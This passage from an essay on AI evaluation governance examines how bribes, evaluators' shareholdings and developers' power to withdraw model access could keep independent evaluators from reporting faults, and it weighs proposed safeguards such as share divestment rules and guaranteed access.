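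The developer might still be able to afford a bribe. If reporting the fault would cost it $50 million, paying an evaluator $1.5 million to stay silent would be cheap. If all four evaluators examined the model, bribing them would cost at least $6 million, and probably more because each would fear that another might report the fault, but that is still much less than $50 million. Competition alone will not make silence too expensive for a very rich developer, so evaluators also need to face penalties for taking bribes and a good chance of getting caught.

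*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) models such penalties for a smaller problem, in which auditors vote on whether a "skill", an extra component, is safe to add to an AI system. They earn a reward for voting with the majority and lose part of a deposit for voting wrongly. The paper finds that honest voting is the only stable strategy for an auditor, but it assumes that the bribe is smaller than the honest reward. If the reward were $100 and the lost deposit $120, an auditor offered a $500 bribe would gain by taking it. The assumption may be reasonable for a minor skill, but not for a model worth billions of dollars.

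### Evaluators' own investments

An evaluator's staff may also lose money by reporting a fault. Many people who understand advanced AI have worked for a developer and own shares in it. If an employee holds $2 million of a developer's shares and an adverse report would reduce their value by 10 per cent, reporting a fault would lose that employee $200,000. This gives the employee much the same reason to stay silent as a bribe would, even though nobody has offered one.

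*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests making experts with ties to AI companies sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards of private regulators, or limiting how many of them each regulator may employ. *Frontier AI Auditing* would ban lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let other experts take part if they disclose their shares. A stricter rule might leave too few qualified people. This is a drawback of having many evaluators, since each new one needs experts without such ties.

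### Access that a developer can withdraw

An evaluator that refuses a developer's fees can still depend on the developer for access to its models. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* reports that insiders said they couldn't publicly oppose AI companies without losing access. The insiders are unnamed, and the essay was written by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. But one reader who rejected much of the essay thought this was a much better criticism than its complaints about friendships between evaluators and developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could cost them future access.

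Suppose an evaluator is funded by donations, and its donors would give $4 million less over the coming years if it lost access to one of five developers. It would then have as much to lose by reporting a fault as the evaluator in the example that charges fees.

Competition between evaluators makes a developer's threat to withdraw access more believable. A developer that excludes its only outside evaluator has to explain why nobody else is checking its models. If three others are willing to do the work, the developer can exclude the strictest evaluator and still say that independent experts have tested everything.

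Besley and Prat's model of interviews might suggest the opposite, because an exclusive interview loses value when the prime minister gives one to every newspaper. Some of the value of access works the same way, since an evaluator gains less prestige from testing a new model if ten others are testing it too. But an evaluator needs access to do its job, however many rivals have it, so this part of the value doesn't shrink as the market grows.

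Competition between developers may help more. Arnav points to Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers first complained that no car could earn the top rating, but five months later a Volvo did. Carmakers now take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. Similarly, once one AI developer accepts independent tests, its competitors' refusals become more noticeable. This gives developers a reason to accept testing, but not necessarily to choose strict evaluators, unless customers can tell them from lenient ones.

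A law could also guarantee access for evaluators that meet certain standards, so that a developer couldn't punish one by shutting it out. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a narrower protection, under which developers could not sue researchers or suspend their accounts for responsible safety testing. Developers could promise this now, without a law. That promise would protect people who test models already on sale, but an evaluator would still need the developer's permission to examine a model before its release.
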